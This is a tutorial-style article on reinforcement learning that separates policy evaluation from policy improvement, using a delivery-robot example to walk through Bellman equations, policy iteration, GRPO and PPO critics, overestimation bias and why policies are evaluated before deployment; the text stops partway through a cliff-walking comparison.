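# Policy value estimation and policy improvement in reinforcement learning: how the two differ, and how to estimate a policy's value before deployment

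## Two problems: finding a good policy and measuring a given one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions from rewards. After each decision, the agent receives a number, the reward, and finds itself in a new situation where it has to decide again. It isn't told which decisions were right and has to learn from the rewards alone, even though a decision that earns a high reward now may lead to much lower rewards later. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes programs that learned in this way to play backgammon and Go, and others that manage computer memory or tailor web pages to their visitors.

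Reinforcement learning involves two distinct problems. The first is finding a policy, or way of acting, that earns the most reward, which researchers call optimisation or control. The second is working out how much reward a given policy will earn, which they call policy evaluation or prediction. People easily confuse the two, partly because nearly every algorithm that searches for a good policy includes an evaluation step. Someone deciding whether to deploy a trained system faces the second problem, because the search is over and they need to know how well the one resulting policy will perform.

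### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state s′. Two functions describe the environment completely: r(s, a), the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′|s, a), the probability that doing so leads to state s′.

This framework is deliberately abstract. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, the agent runs a bioreactor, a vat in which bacteria make a useful chemical. The actions are target temperatures and stirring rates, the state is a list of sensor readings and the ingredients in the vat, and the reward is the rate at which the bacteria produce the chemical. Actions and states can be as complicated as the task requires, but the reward is always a single number.

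"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. For example, if a robot behaves differently with a flat battery than with a full one, the state has to include the charge level.

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in every state, including states the agent rarely reaches. A policy is deterministic if it puts all the probability in each state on one action, and stochastic otherwise.

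### What a policy is worth

To compare policies we need a score for a whole run, and that score is the return, the total reward with later rewards discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about 35% as much. Many tasks have no natural end, so the plain sum of their rewards could grow without limit. Discounting keeps the sum finite as long as γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. For tasks that do end, such as a hand of blackjack, γ can be 1, and the return is then the plain sum of the rewards.

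The return varies from run to run, because the environment is random and the policy may be too. So the quantity of interest is its expectation, and it comes in three versions:

- The state value V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows π.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent starts in s, takes action a first (whether or not π would have chosen it), and follows π from then on.
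- The policy value J(π) is the expected return over the situations in which the policy actually starts. It is the average of V over the starting states, each weighted by how often runs begin there.

V and Q are both defined for a particular policy, because what happens after a state depends on how the agent behaves.

Evaluation takes a policy π and returns a number, J(π), or a table of numbers if we want V for every state. Optimisation takes only the environment and the actions it allows, and returns a policy.

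### A robot with two routes

For example, suppose a delivery robot at a depot has two routes. The long route gives a reward of 1 and always brings the robot back to the depot. The short route always gives a reward of 2, but one time in ten the robot gets stuck. A stuck robot earns nothing and has an even chance of getting free at each step. The discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
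|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Long route | 1 | Depot |
| Depot | Short route | 2 | Depot with probability 0.9, stuck with probability 0.1 |
| Stuck | (no choice) | 0 | Depot with probability 0.5, stuck with probability 0.5 |

Sutton and Barto describe a more complex robot of this kind, which collects empty cans and can drain its battery while searching. It loses 3 points every time someone has to rescue it. The delivery robot has no such penalty and loses only time when it gets stuck.

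Take the policy "always long". What is it worth? From the depot the robot earns 1 and is back at the depot one step later, where its prospects are exactly what they were before, except that everything now counts for 0.9 as much. So

V(depot) = 1 + 0.9 V(depot),

which gives V(depot) = 10. That agrees with the sum of an endless stream of 1s. If the robot starts out stuck, it earns 0 and then is equally likely to be free or still stuck:

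V(stuck) = 0 + 0.9 [0.5 V(depot) + 0.5 V(stuck)] = 4.5 + 0.45 V(stuck),

and so V(stuck) = 4.5/0.55, or about 8.18. Under "always long" a robot that starts at the depot never gets stuck, but V still assigns a value to the stuck state, because someone could start the robot there. If every run begins at the depot, J(π) = 10. If one run in four begins with the robot stuck, J(π) = 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 8.18, about 9.55. The policy is the same in both cases, and its value differs because the starting conditions do.

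Nothing in this calculation used the short route. If it paid 200 instead of 2, "always long" would still be worth exactly 10.

### Why evaluation is the easier equation

The two lines of arithmetic above are a case of the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It rests on a simple fact about returns: today's return is the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step onward. Taking expectations under a policy π gives, for every state,

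V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) ].

In words, the value of a state is the reward we expect next, plus the discounted value of wherever we expect to land. Since π does not change, we can average over its actions once and for all. That leaves one expected reward per state, which we collect in a vector r, and one set of transition probabilities per state, which we collect in a matrix P. The whole system then fits on one line:

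V = r + γPV.

For "always long", with the depot first and the stuck state second, r is (1, 0) and the rows of P are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The equation is linear in the unknown values, so n states give n linear equations in n unknowns. When γ is below 1, they have exactly one solution, V = (I − γP)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix.

Iterative policy evaluation, as Sutton and Barto call it, finds the same values without inverting a matrix. It starts from any guess, puts that guess into the right-hand side of the equation, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats. From a starting guess of zero, the estimate of the depot's value under "always long" goes 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, reaching about 9.90 after 44 rounds. The estimates converge to the true values under the same conditions that guarantee those values exist.

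Now suppose we want the best policy. Write V∗(s) for the highest value that any policy achieves from state s. In place of the average over the policy's actions there is now a choice of the best one:

V∗(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) V∗(s′) ].

This is the Bellman optimality equation. At the depot it reads

V∗(depot) = max { 1 + 0.9 V∗(depot), 2 + 0.81 V∗(depot) + 0.09 V∗(stuck) },

with the long route on the left of the comma and the short route on the right. The maximum makes the equation nonlinear. We cannot simply collect terms and solve, because which of the two expressions applies depends on the values we are trying to find. The solution here is V∗(depot) ≈ 17.19 and V∗(stuck) ≈ 14.06. It is easy to check: with those numbers the long route comes to about 16.47 and the short route to 17.19, so the short route is the larger and the equation balances. The best policy is "always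 short".

A person choosing once between two routes can try both, but the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With n states and k actions in each, there are kⁿ policies, so 50 states with two actions each give about 10¹⁵. Dynamic programming, the family of methods that solve Bellman's equations by repeated updating, finds an optimal policy without listing them all, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. That is still far too slow for a game like backgammon, which has roughly 10²⁰ states.

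If we only want a policy's value at one starting state, we can run the policy from there many times and average the returns. Sutton and Barto point out that the computation this takes does not depend on how many states the problem has. Estimating J(π) for one candidate policy can therefore take far less computation than finding the best policy for every state.

### Whose data

So far we have assumed that r and P are known. In most real problems they are unknown, so evaluation and optimisation both have to work from records of what happened when some policy ran, and it matters which policy produced them.

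The target policy is the one whose value we want to know, and the behaviour policy is the one that produced the data. Data are on-policy if these are the same policy and off-policy if they differ. Sutton and Barto mention a conventional controller and a human expert as possible sources of off-policy data. Such data are attractive because they already exist, and no one has to deploy an untried policy to get them.

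Estimating a target policy's value from logs of a different behaviour policy requires a condition called coverage. In each state, the behaviour policy must at least occasionally take every action that the target policy might take there. Suppose the delivery robot has been driving the long route for a year and its owner wants to know what "always short" would earn. The logs contain no short trips, so even another ten years of them would not help the owner estimate how often the robot would get stuck on the short route. If the robot had chosen its route by tossing a coin at the depot each time, the logs would cover both routes and the owner could estimate the value of either policy.

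### What each answer leaves open

"Always long" is worth 10 at the depot. Another policy is worth 17.19, but we can't learn that by measuring "always long" more carefully, because we already know its value exactly.

Sutton and Barto's examples have the same gap. In one, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid where two special squares give large rewards. They evaluate the policy of moving at random by solving the linear system, and its best square has a value of 8.8. Under the best policy, the same square has a value of 24.4. In another example, they simulate 500,000 games of blackjack for a player who stops drawing cards only at 20 or 21. This estimates the policy's value very well, but the policy is a poor way to play. When they search for the best policy, they find one almost identical to the "basic" strategy that Edward Thorp published in 1966.

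Optimisation, in turn, doesn't establish whether the best policy is good enough to use. "Always short" is optimal, meaning that no other available policy has a higher expected return, but it still strands the robot on one trip in ten. Over ten trips, the chance of getting stuck at least once is about 65%. Whether that is tolerable depends on where the robot gets stuck and who has to fetch it.

The same book has a starker example, in which a gambler tries to reach $100 by betting on a coin that comes up heads 40% of the time. He stops when he reaches $100 or runs out of money. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so a policy's value is its probability of success. When he has $50, the book's optimal policy stakes all of it on one toss, which wins 40% of the time and otherwise leaves him with nothing. Although no policy does better, a sensible person might still decline to play.

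When a problem is small enough to solve exactly, and r and P are known, finding the optimal policy also measures it, because solving the optimality equation gives V∗, the value of that policy. This is how the gambler can read off his 40%. But in nearly every problem of practical size, the agent learns from data and approximates. The search then ends with a policy that is probably good and some value estimates that the algorithm produced along the way, and someone still has to measure the policy's actual value.

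### Where the distinction comes from

Both problems were present when the theory began in the 1950s, but optimisation got most of the attention. In the preface to *Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1957) described the mathematician's task as maximising a function, and noted in passing that this function "serves the purpose of evaluating policies".

Ronald Howard separated the two problems into distinct steps as a result of a commercial study for the American retailer Sears, Roebuck on how to mail catalogues. Howard (2002) recalled the study in *Comments on the Origin and Application of Markov Decision Processes*. The model had about 50 states and moved once a season, and the reward was the marginal profit less the cost of the catalogues. Howard found the best policy by value iteration, which applies the optimality equation repeatedly until the values settle, on a vacuum-tube computer. The model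 predicted a gain of a few percent in profit, or several million dollars a year.

Sears tested the prediction by first applying the new policy to a selected group of customers whose purchases it monitored closely. The results supported the model. Sears later applied the policy to the full customer list, and the results were again close to the predictions. So one of the earliest applications of the theory included a trial whose sole purpose was to measure a policy that the search had already produced.

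The study led Howard to suspect that there was a more direct way to find the best policy than value iteration, and after about six months he had one, policy iteration. It alternates between calculating the value of the current policy and using those values to pick a better one. Howard's book on the method (1960) gave each half its own heading, "The Value-Determination Operation" and "The Policy-Improvement Routine". He later said that he had not known of Bellman's ideas on policy iteration at the time, although his adviser might have. The statistician David Blackwell, who later worked on the discounted problem, described it purely as choosing the policy with the highest total expected income, and credited Howard's book with solving it.

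Evaluation became a subject of study in its own right when researchers began to ask how a program could learn values from experience. Sutton (1988) treated learning to predict as a basic kind of learning, useful for much more than choosing actions, and gave the first formal results on temporal-difference methods, which adjust each prediction towards the one that follows it. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto call evaluation the prediction problem and the search for a good policy the control problem, and in chapter after chapter they cover prediction first and then build control on it. They say they compute a policy's value because it helps them find better policies.

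## How learning algorithms use policy evaluation to improve a policy

Once we know a policy's values, we can test a change to the policy without running it. Take the delivery robot under "always long", where V(depot) = 10 and V(stuck) ≈ 8.18. What would the robot earn if it took the short route once and the long route ever after? The answer is an action value:

Q(depot, short) = 2 + 0.9 [0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8.18] ≈ 10.84.

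This is more than 10, so a single short trip is worth making. The policy improvement theorem implies that the robot should take the short route every time it is at the depot.

### The policy improvement theorem

Write V and Q for the values under the current policy π, and V′ for the values under a new policy π′. For simplicity, let both policies be deterministic, so that π′(s) is the action π′ takes in state s. Suppose that in every state, taking the new policy's action once and then going back to π is at least as good as following π throughout:

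Q(s, π′(s)) ≥ V(s).

Then V′(s) ≥ V(s) in every state. Wherever the first inequality is strict, the second is strict too.

To prove this, we write out Q and apply the assumption again at each new state. The expectations below are over runs of π′, and S₁, S₂ and so on are the states it reaches:

V(s) ≤ Q(s, π′(s))
= E[R₁ + γV(S₁)]
≤ E[R₁ + γQ(S₁, π′(S₁))]
= E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²V(S₂)]
≤ …
≤ E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …] = V′(s).

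After k rounds, the old policy's values contribute only a term weighted by γᵏ. As k grows, this term shrinks to zero, leaving the new policy's return.

The greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest Q in each state, always satisfies the assumption. Howard's policy iteration switches to this policy after every evaluation. For the robot, the algorithm switches from "always long" to "always short" and solves the linear equations again, which gives the depot its optimal value of 17.19. The long route is worse under these values, so the algorithm stops. When no switch helps, the values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, so the policy is optimal. The algorithm always reaches this point because there are finitely many deterministic policies and each one it visits is better than the last.

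Policy iteration often reaches an optimal policy quickly. Sutton and Barto describe a car rental firm that has to decide how many cars to move between its two branches overnight. Each branch holds between 0 and 20 cars, so there are 441 states. Starting from a policy of never moving any cars, policy iteration reaches the optimal policy after four improvements.

The improvement step showed that "always short" is better than "always long", but it didn't show how good "always short" is. The 10.84 is the value of taking one short trip and then long trips forever. We had to evaluate the new policy to learn that it is worth 17.19.

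### How large the improvement is

The gain from a single change of action is called the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). For the short route it is about 0.836. The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, gives the total gain as a sum of these advantages over runs of the new policy:

J(π′) − J(π) = E[ A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + … ].

The advantages are those of the old policy, but the states and actions come from the new one. The lemma holds because the value terms from successive steps cancel. A(s₀, a₀) is the average of R₁ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀), and the next term in the sum contributes −γV(s₁), which cancels the +γV(s₁). The same happens at every later step, so only the discounted rewards and −V(s₀) remain. Their sum is the new policy's return minus the old policy's value.

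To calculate the robot's gain, we need its expected number of visits to the depot under "always short", with a visit t steps into the run weighted by γᵗ. Solving two linear equations gives 8.594 discounted visits to the depot and 1.406 discounted steps spent stuck, which add up to the 10 discounted steps in an endless run. A stuck robot has no choice to make, so its advantage is zero. The gain is therefore 8.594 × 0.836 ≈ 7.19, which equals the difference between 17.19 and 10. *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) states the lemma in this form. Other papers, such as *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), scale the visits to add up to 1 and multiply the result by 1/(1 − γ).

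The lemma requires the new policy's visits, but before running the new policy we usually have only the old policy's, so many algorithms use those instead. Under "always long", the robot is at the depot on every step, which makes 10 discounted visits and gives a predicted gain of 8.36, which is slightly too high.

The true change can fall much further below the predicted gain. Suppose a stuck robot could spin its wheels, which loses 10 points a step and doesn't free it any sooner. Suppose also that the policy has a single adjustable setting, and turning it up makes the robot both take the short route and spin its wheels when stuck. Under "always long" the robot never gets stuck, so data from that policy give the spinning no weight and the predicted gain is still 8.36. The true change is 7.19 − 1.406 × 10, or about −6.9, so the new policy is worth 3.1 instead of 10. An appendix to *Muesli*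 (2021) makes the general point that maximising estimated advantage on an older policy's data can produce a worse policy.

For this reason, *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) and many later methods limit how much the policy can change in one update. If the change is small enough, a lower bound guarantees that the policy's value rises. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) applies the same bound to agents built on language models.

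### Methods that evaluate less

Policy iteration evaluates each policy exactly before changing it, which is often more than the improvement step needs. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent on a four-by-four grid loses a point for every move until it reaches one of two opposite corners. If the agent moves at random, the true values range from −14 to −22. After three sweeps of iterative evaluation, the estimates are still between −2.4 and −3.0, but the greedy policy for those estimates is already optimal.

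Value iteration takes advantage of this and improves the policy after every sweep. On the robot problem, after one sweep from zero, the depot's estimated value is only 2, but the greedy policy is already "always short", whose actual value is 17.19. Modified policy iteration lies between value iteration and policy iteration, running several sweeps between improvements. Bertsekas (2010), in *Approximate Policy Iteration*, reports that a moderate number of sweeps has proved most efficient in practice.

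All of these methods need to know r and P. Temporal-difference learning needs only experience. After each step from s to s′ with reward R, it computes the error

δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

and moves V(s) a small fraction of the way towards removing it. If the robot has learned the values of "always long" and now tries the short route, it gets δ = 2 + 9 − 10 = 1 when it returns safely and δ = 2 + 7.36 − 10 = −0.64 when it gets stuck. The average of the two, weighted 0.9 and 0.1, is 0.836, the advantage of the short route. A temporal-difference error is thus a noisy measurement of an advantage, and it is available after a single step.

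Updating one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping. The alternative is to wait for the run to end and use the actual return. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. With λ near 1, the estimates have less systematic error but more random noise, so they need more samples (Bertsekas, 2011, *Lambda-Policy Iteration*).

To improve a policy without a model, an algorithm usually learns Q instead of V, because choosing an action from V alone requires knowing where each action leads. Q-learning updates its estimates using the highest estimated action value in the next state, which tends to make them too high. It does some evaluation and some improvement at each step, without completing either. Sutton and Barto call this general pattern generalised policy iteration and say it describes almost all reinforcement learning methods. They note that the two processes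 interfere, since changing the policy typically makes the current values wrong for the new policy.

Policy-gradient methods can work without learned values. The policy has adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and the algorithm changes them to make each action it took more likely, in proportion to the return that followed. This works on average but is very noisy. If the robot picks its route by tossing a coin, the long route is worth 13.48 and the short route 14.25, so after almost any run the algorithm raises the probability of whichever route the robot took. It learns to prefer the short route only because its probability is raised by slightly more on average.

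Subtracting a baseline from the return fixes much of this. With a baseline of 13.87, the value of the depot under the coin-tossing policy, the pushes average −0.39 for the long route and +0.39 for the short one. Any baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged, because the action probabilities always add up to 1 and pushing all of them equally has no effect. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) describes the value function as the baseline that minimises the noise. Strictly, the best baseline also takes into account how strongly each action affects the parameters, but the value function is usually close.

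Actor-critic methods learn that baseline during training. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate of V. If the critic serves only as a baseline, its errors add noise but don't change the direction of the average update. But those errors can move the average update in the wrong direction if the critic's predictions also replace rewards that haven't been observed yet, as in a temporal-difference error.

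### Critics and groups in language-model training

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Often the only reward comes at the end, for instance 1 if the answer to a maths problem is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training algorithm therefore needs an estimate of how well the model was expected to do, and the two most common algorithms compute that estimate in different ways.

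Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a critic, usually a second neural network of about the same size as the model. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the critic's role as predicting the expected value of each state, so that the algorithm can compare the reward it received with that prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each one with the group's average. Answer i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

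Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The two algorithms are very similar apart from how they construct the advantage, which *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) identifies as the whole difference between them. The paper also notes that GRPO typically gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

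A critic could in principle do better than this. If a model reasons correctly for a page and then makes a slip, an accurate critic's estimate of the expected reward would drop at the slip, and the update could penalise those tokens in particular. But *GRPO-λ* (2025) notes that PPO's critic helps only if it is reasonably accurate, which is hard to achieve when the only signal is one binary reward at the end. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, attributes PPO's instability on long sequences to inaccurate value estimates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the critic's predictions are noisiest early in training, and that a separate critic for a 70-billion-parameter model takes another 140 gigabytes of memory.

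GRPO's average avoids the systematic error of a badly trained critic, but it estimates the value of the prompt, V(s₀), from very few samples. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) criticises it for this, because a noisy baseline makes the advantages noisy. In the example above, if the model's true success rate is 25%, the average of eight answers has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. That may be good enough for training, where the noise averages out over thousands of prompts. Measuring the success rate on that one problem with a standard error of 1.5 points would take more than 800 answers.

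So a critic is worth training when it can learn to value partial answers, and a group average is the better choice when it can't and repeated attempts are easy to generate. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in DeepSeek's own results, GRPO improved mathematical reasoning while using less memory. Repeated attempts aren't possible in every setting, though. A hospital, for example, can't restart a patient's treatment from the same condition the way a language model can restart from the same prompt.

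### How evaluation errors reach the policy

How much harm can a wrong value estimate do? Suppose that every evaluation in policy iteration is within δ of the true value in every state. Then the policies eventually stay within

2γδ / (1 − γ)²

of the optimal value in every state, a result that Bertsekas takes from his earlier book with John Tsitsiklis. Roughly, one decision can cost 2γδ, because the estimates may overrate the chosen action by γδ and underrate the best one by the same amount. The policy can repeat that mistake at every step, which gives a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The next round then starts from a policy that is already flawed, and the accumulation over rounds gives the other factor.

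With γ = 0.9, the bound is 180δ. For the robot, an evaluation error of 0.1 would allow a shortfall of 18, which is more than the best policy is worth. If the policies converge, the bound falls to 2γδ/(1 − γ), or 1.8 for the robot. Some problems reach the larger bound, but Bertsekas says it is usually pessimistic in practice. *Trust Region Policy Optimization with Optimal Transport Discrepancies* (2022) gives a similar result for a single update in one trust-region method. If the estimated advantages are wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ).

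The policy isn't guaranteed to settle down either. In a simplified version of a two-state example from Bertsekas, an agent in state 1 can stay and earn 1, or move to state 2 and earn nothing. From state 2 it always returns to state 1, again earning nothing. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to stay, and the true values of the two states under it are 10 and 9. Suppose the value estimate has only one adjustable number, w, and gives state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w. If we fit w to experience of staying in state 1, we get w = 10, so state 2 appears to be worth 20 and the greedy policy moves there. Under that policy the agent earns nothing, so w falls to 0. Staying then looks better again, and the cycle repeats forever. Bertsekas suggests that such oscillation may explain why approximate policy iteration did poorly in some studies of the game Tetris.

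The data are another source of error. Running the current policy gives plenty of information about the states it visits often but little about the rest, so the value estimates may be badly wrong for the states that a new policy would visit. The common remedy is to mix in some random actions or use data from other policies, but this makes the data off-policy, which can cause a more serious failure.

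### When temporal-difference learning diverges

Sutton and Barto illustrate the problem with a single transition. Two states again have the estimated values w and 2w, and the agent moves from the first to the second with a reward of 0. The temporal-difference error is

δ = 0 + γ(2w) − w = (2γ − 1)w.

Let γ = 0.9 and w = 10, so that δ = 8. The first state looks undervalued, and an update with a step size of 0.1 raises w to 10.8. But this also raises the second state's value from 20 to 21.6, so the error grows. Each update multiplies w by 1.08, and after 100 updates it is about 22,000, even if every reward is zero. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it, and w grows this way for any γ above 0.5.

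This happens only if the algorithm repeatedly updates on that transition without updating on what happens after the second state. If the data came from the target policy, the algorithm would also update on the transition out of the second state each time it was reached, and those updates would bring w back down. With off-policy data, the behaviour policy may leave the second state by actions that the target policy never takes. Those transitions have zero weight, so no update corrects the estimate.

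Leemon Baird constructed an example with seven states, two actions and no rewards, so every true value is zero. The estimate has eight adjustable weights and can represent these values exactly. Yet the weights grow without limit for any positive step size, even when the algorithm uses exact expectations instead of random samples. The weights converge if the updates instead follow the distribution of states that the target policy visits.

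Sutton and Barto conclude that divergence is a danger when a method combines function approximation (estimating values with fewer adjustable numbers than there are states), bootstrapping, and off-policy data, which they call the deadly triad. Any two of these are safe without the third. They stress that the danger doesn't come from trying to improve the policy, since it appears even when the task is only to evaluate a fixed one.

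Large problems need function approximation, so the usual choice is whether to give up bootstrapping or off-policy training. Methods that use complete returns, as GRPO does, avoid bootstrapping but can need much more data when runs are long. Some modified temporal-difference methods converge on off-policy data. On Baird's example, one of these was still far from the right values after 1,000 sweeps, and another converges in theory but is so noisy that Sutton and Barto could hardly get consistent results from it. Ordinary Q-learning may avoid diverging if the behaviour policy stays close to the greedy one. Sutton and Barto knew of no case where it had diverged under those conditions, but also of no proof that it couldn't.

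### What improvement needs from the estimates

Bertsekas calls it a reasonable hypothesis that more accurate values lead to better policies, but one that may fail in a given problem. It can fail because the improvement step depends only on which action has the highest estimate. Under "always long", the true action values at the depot are 10 for the long route and 10.84 for the short one. If the estimates are 10.5 and 10.34, each is off by only 0.5, but the long route now ranks higher. The robot then keeps to the long route and misses a gain of 7.19.

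Much larger errors can leave policy improvement unaffected if they are the same for every action. Adding 100 to both action values makes them 110 and 110.84. The short route's value is still higher by 0.84, so policy iteration makes the same switch as before. Similarly, in GRPO, adding 5 to every reward raises the group's mean by 5 and leaves every advantage unchanged. But someone who used the shifted action values to forecast the policy's performance would expect "always long" to earn 110, when it earns 10.

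## Why a training result is not a safety assessment

An algorithm can improve a policy using inaccurate value estimates, as long as they rank the actions correctly. But deciding whether to deploy the policy requires an absolute measure of how well it performs. If a hospital tolerates at most one harmful dose in a thousand, it needs to know how often a new dosing policy gives harmful doses, not just that it beats last week's version.

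The hospital also needs to know how far off the number might be, since a 95% success rate is much less certain after 20 trials than after 20,000. The number has to apply to the exact policy that will run, because training can make a policy worse as well as better. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza et al., 2026) describes policies that repeatedly improve, deteriorate and recover during training, so a score may not hold a few updates later. The number should also be available before deployment, because an untested policy could do harm as soon as it runs.

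Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, turn these requirements into a rule. Suppose a hand-written controller runs a chemical plant, and an algorithm has learned a new policy from the plant's records. Under the rule, the operators should switch to the new policy only if a confidence lower bound on its value is higher than the current controller's value. Ordinary training doesn't produce this bound, which is a number computed from data that exceeds the true value with at most a stated probability, such as 5%.

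### Why an optimal policy still needs evaluation

Even a provably optimal policy needs evaluation, because the proof that no other policy could do better holds only for the reward and the model of the environment used in training.

"Always short" is the delivery robot's best policy, worth 17.19, if the rewards and probabilities in its table are right. But suppose the owner also pays a call-out fee equivalent to 10 points each time the robot gets stuck, and the reward doesn't include it. The average short trip then earns 1 instead of 2, so "always short" is worth 8.59, less than the 10 for "always long".

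The model can be wrong too. If the robot really gets stuck on three short trips in ten, "always short" is still the best policy, but it is worth 13.41 instead of 17.19. Solving the optimality equation again wouldn't reveal either mistake, because the calculation would use the same wrong numbers.

### Picking the best of many policies

Suppose a team trains 20 policies that all have a true success rate of 0.5, tests each on 100 episodes (complete runs of the task), and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score has a standard error of 0.05, and the highest of 20 scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winning policy will score about 0.59. On another 100 episodes, it would score 0.5 on average.

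Reporting the highest of the 20 scores introduces bias, even though each test was fair, because the highest score is partly due to luck. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) proves that the highest of several estimates is, on average, never below the highest true value, and gives the conditions under which it is strictly above. Longer tests reduce the bias. With 1,000 episodes per policy, the winner in this example would score about 0.53.

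Selection of this kind is a normal part of training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) trained agents to play Atari games for 50 million steps, tested them every million steps, and kept the best of the about 50 candidate policies for each game. Echevarrieta and colleagues found that common selection rules, such as keeping the final policy or the best of those tested periodically, can also return a policy considerably worse than the best one that training produced. They recommend using separate validation runs to choose the policy, within a fixed computing budget.

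### Taking the highest of several value estimates

Q-learning has the same bias in every update, because it relies on the highest estimated action value in the next state. Suppose a state has m actions, all truly worth 0, and each estimate is off by an independent random amount between −1 and 1. On average, the highest estimate is

(m − 1) / (m + 1),

which is 0.82 for ten actions. The updates then carry this excess back to earlier states. With γ = 0.9, an excess of 0.82 at every step would eventually inflate the action values by 0.9 × 0.82 / (1 − 0.9), or about 7.4.

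The errors don't have to be random to cause overestimation. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if all m actions in a state are equally good, and their value estimates are right on average across the actions but not all correct, then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the mean squared error of the estimates.

Sutton and Barto give an example where this bias leads to bad decisions. An agent can go right, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, or left, to a state with many actions. Each of those actions gives an average reward of −0.1, with a standard deviation of 1. Going left is therefore always a mistake, but Q-learning at first goes left much more often than right, because some of those actions have given high rewards by luck.

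DQN is a version of Q-learning that estimates action values with a neural network. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared its estimates with the returns that the trained policies actually earned, and found that the estimates were too high in all 49 Atari games they tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's scores fell as its value estimates rose. In Pong, however, it played optimally despite slightly inflated estimates.

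The remedy, double Q-learning, uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it, so that an overestimate in the first set doesn't also inflate the value. When Van Hasselt and colleagues applied it to DQN, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. But their second network is only an older copy of the first, so the two share many errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes their method as a partial fix.

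### Learning from fixed data

An agent that keeps interacting with its environment can correct an overestimate. It tries the overrated action, earns less than predicted, and lowers the estimate. An agent that learns from a fixed set of records can't try the action, so it can't correct the estimate this way.

The robot has driven only the long route for a year. If its programmer runs Q-learning on the logs with a starting guess of 20 for both routes, the long route's value falls to 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. The short route's value stays at 20 because the logs contain no short trips. The resulting policy therefore takes the short route, and the depot's estimated value is 20. Both results would be the same if a bridge on the short route had collapsed.

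A neural network estimates the value of an untried action by extrapolating, rather than by keeping its starting guess. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) reports experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one, two agents trained at the same time with the same algorithm and the same data, but only one of them had collected the data. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. In another, an agent learned from a million steps of expert behaviour. It quickly switched to actions the expert hadn't taken, because it overvalued them, and it failed to learn the task.

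*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports results for soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm. After training on expert data for three simulated robots, the algorithm scored between −1.9 and 0.7, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Imitating the recorded actions scored at least 107. The paper's own method lowers the value estimates for actions that the data don't support, so that under certain conditions the policy's estimated value is below its true value. This makes training safer, but the estimate is a poor forecast of performance because it may be far too low.

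### Exploring in training but not in deployment

Many algorithms make the agent sometimes act at random, so that it tries actions it would otherwise avoid. If the developers switch this exploration off before deployment, the policy that earned the training rewards differs from the one they deploy.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with an agent that has to walk across a grid with a cliff along one side. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. During training, it acts at random 10% of the time. They compare two algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA. Q-learning updates its estimates using the highest value among the possible next actions, while SARSA uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is random.

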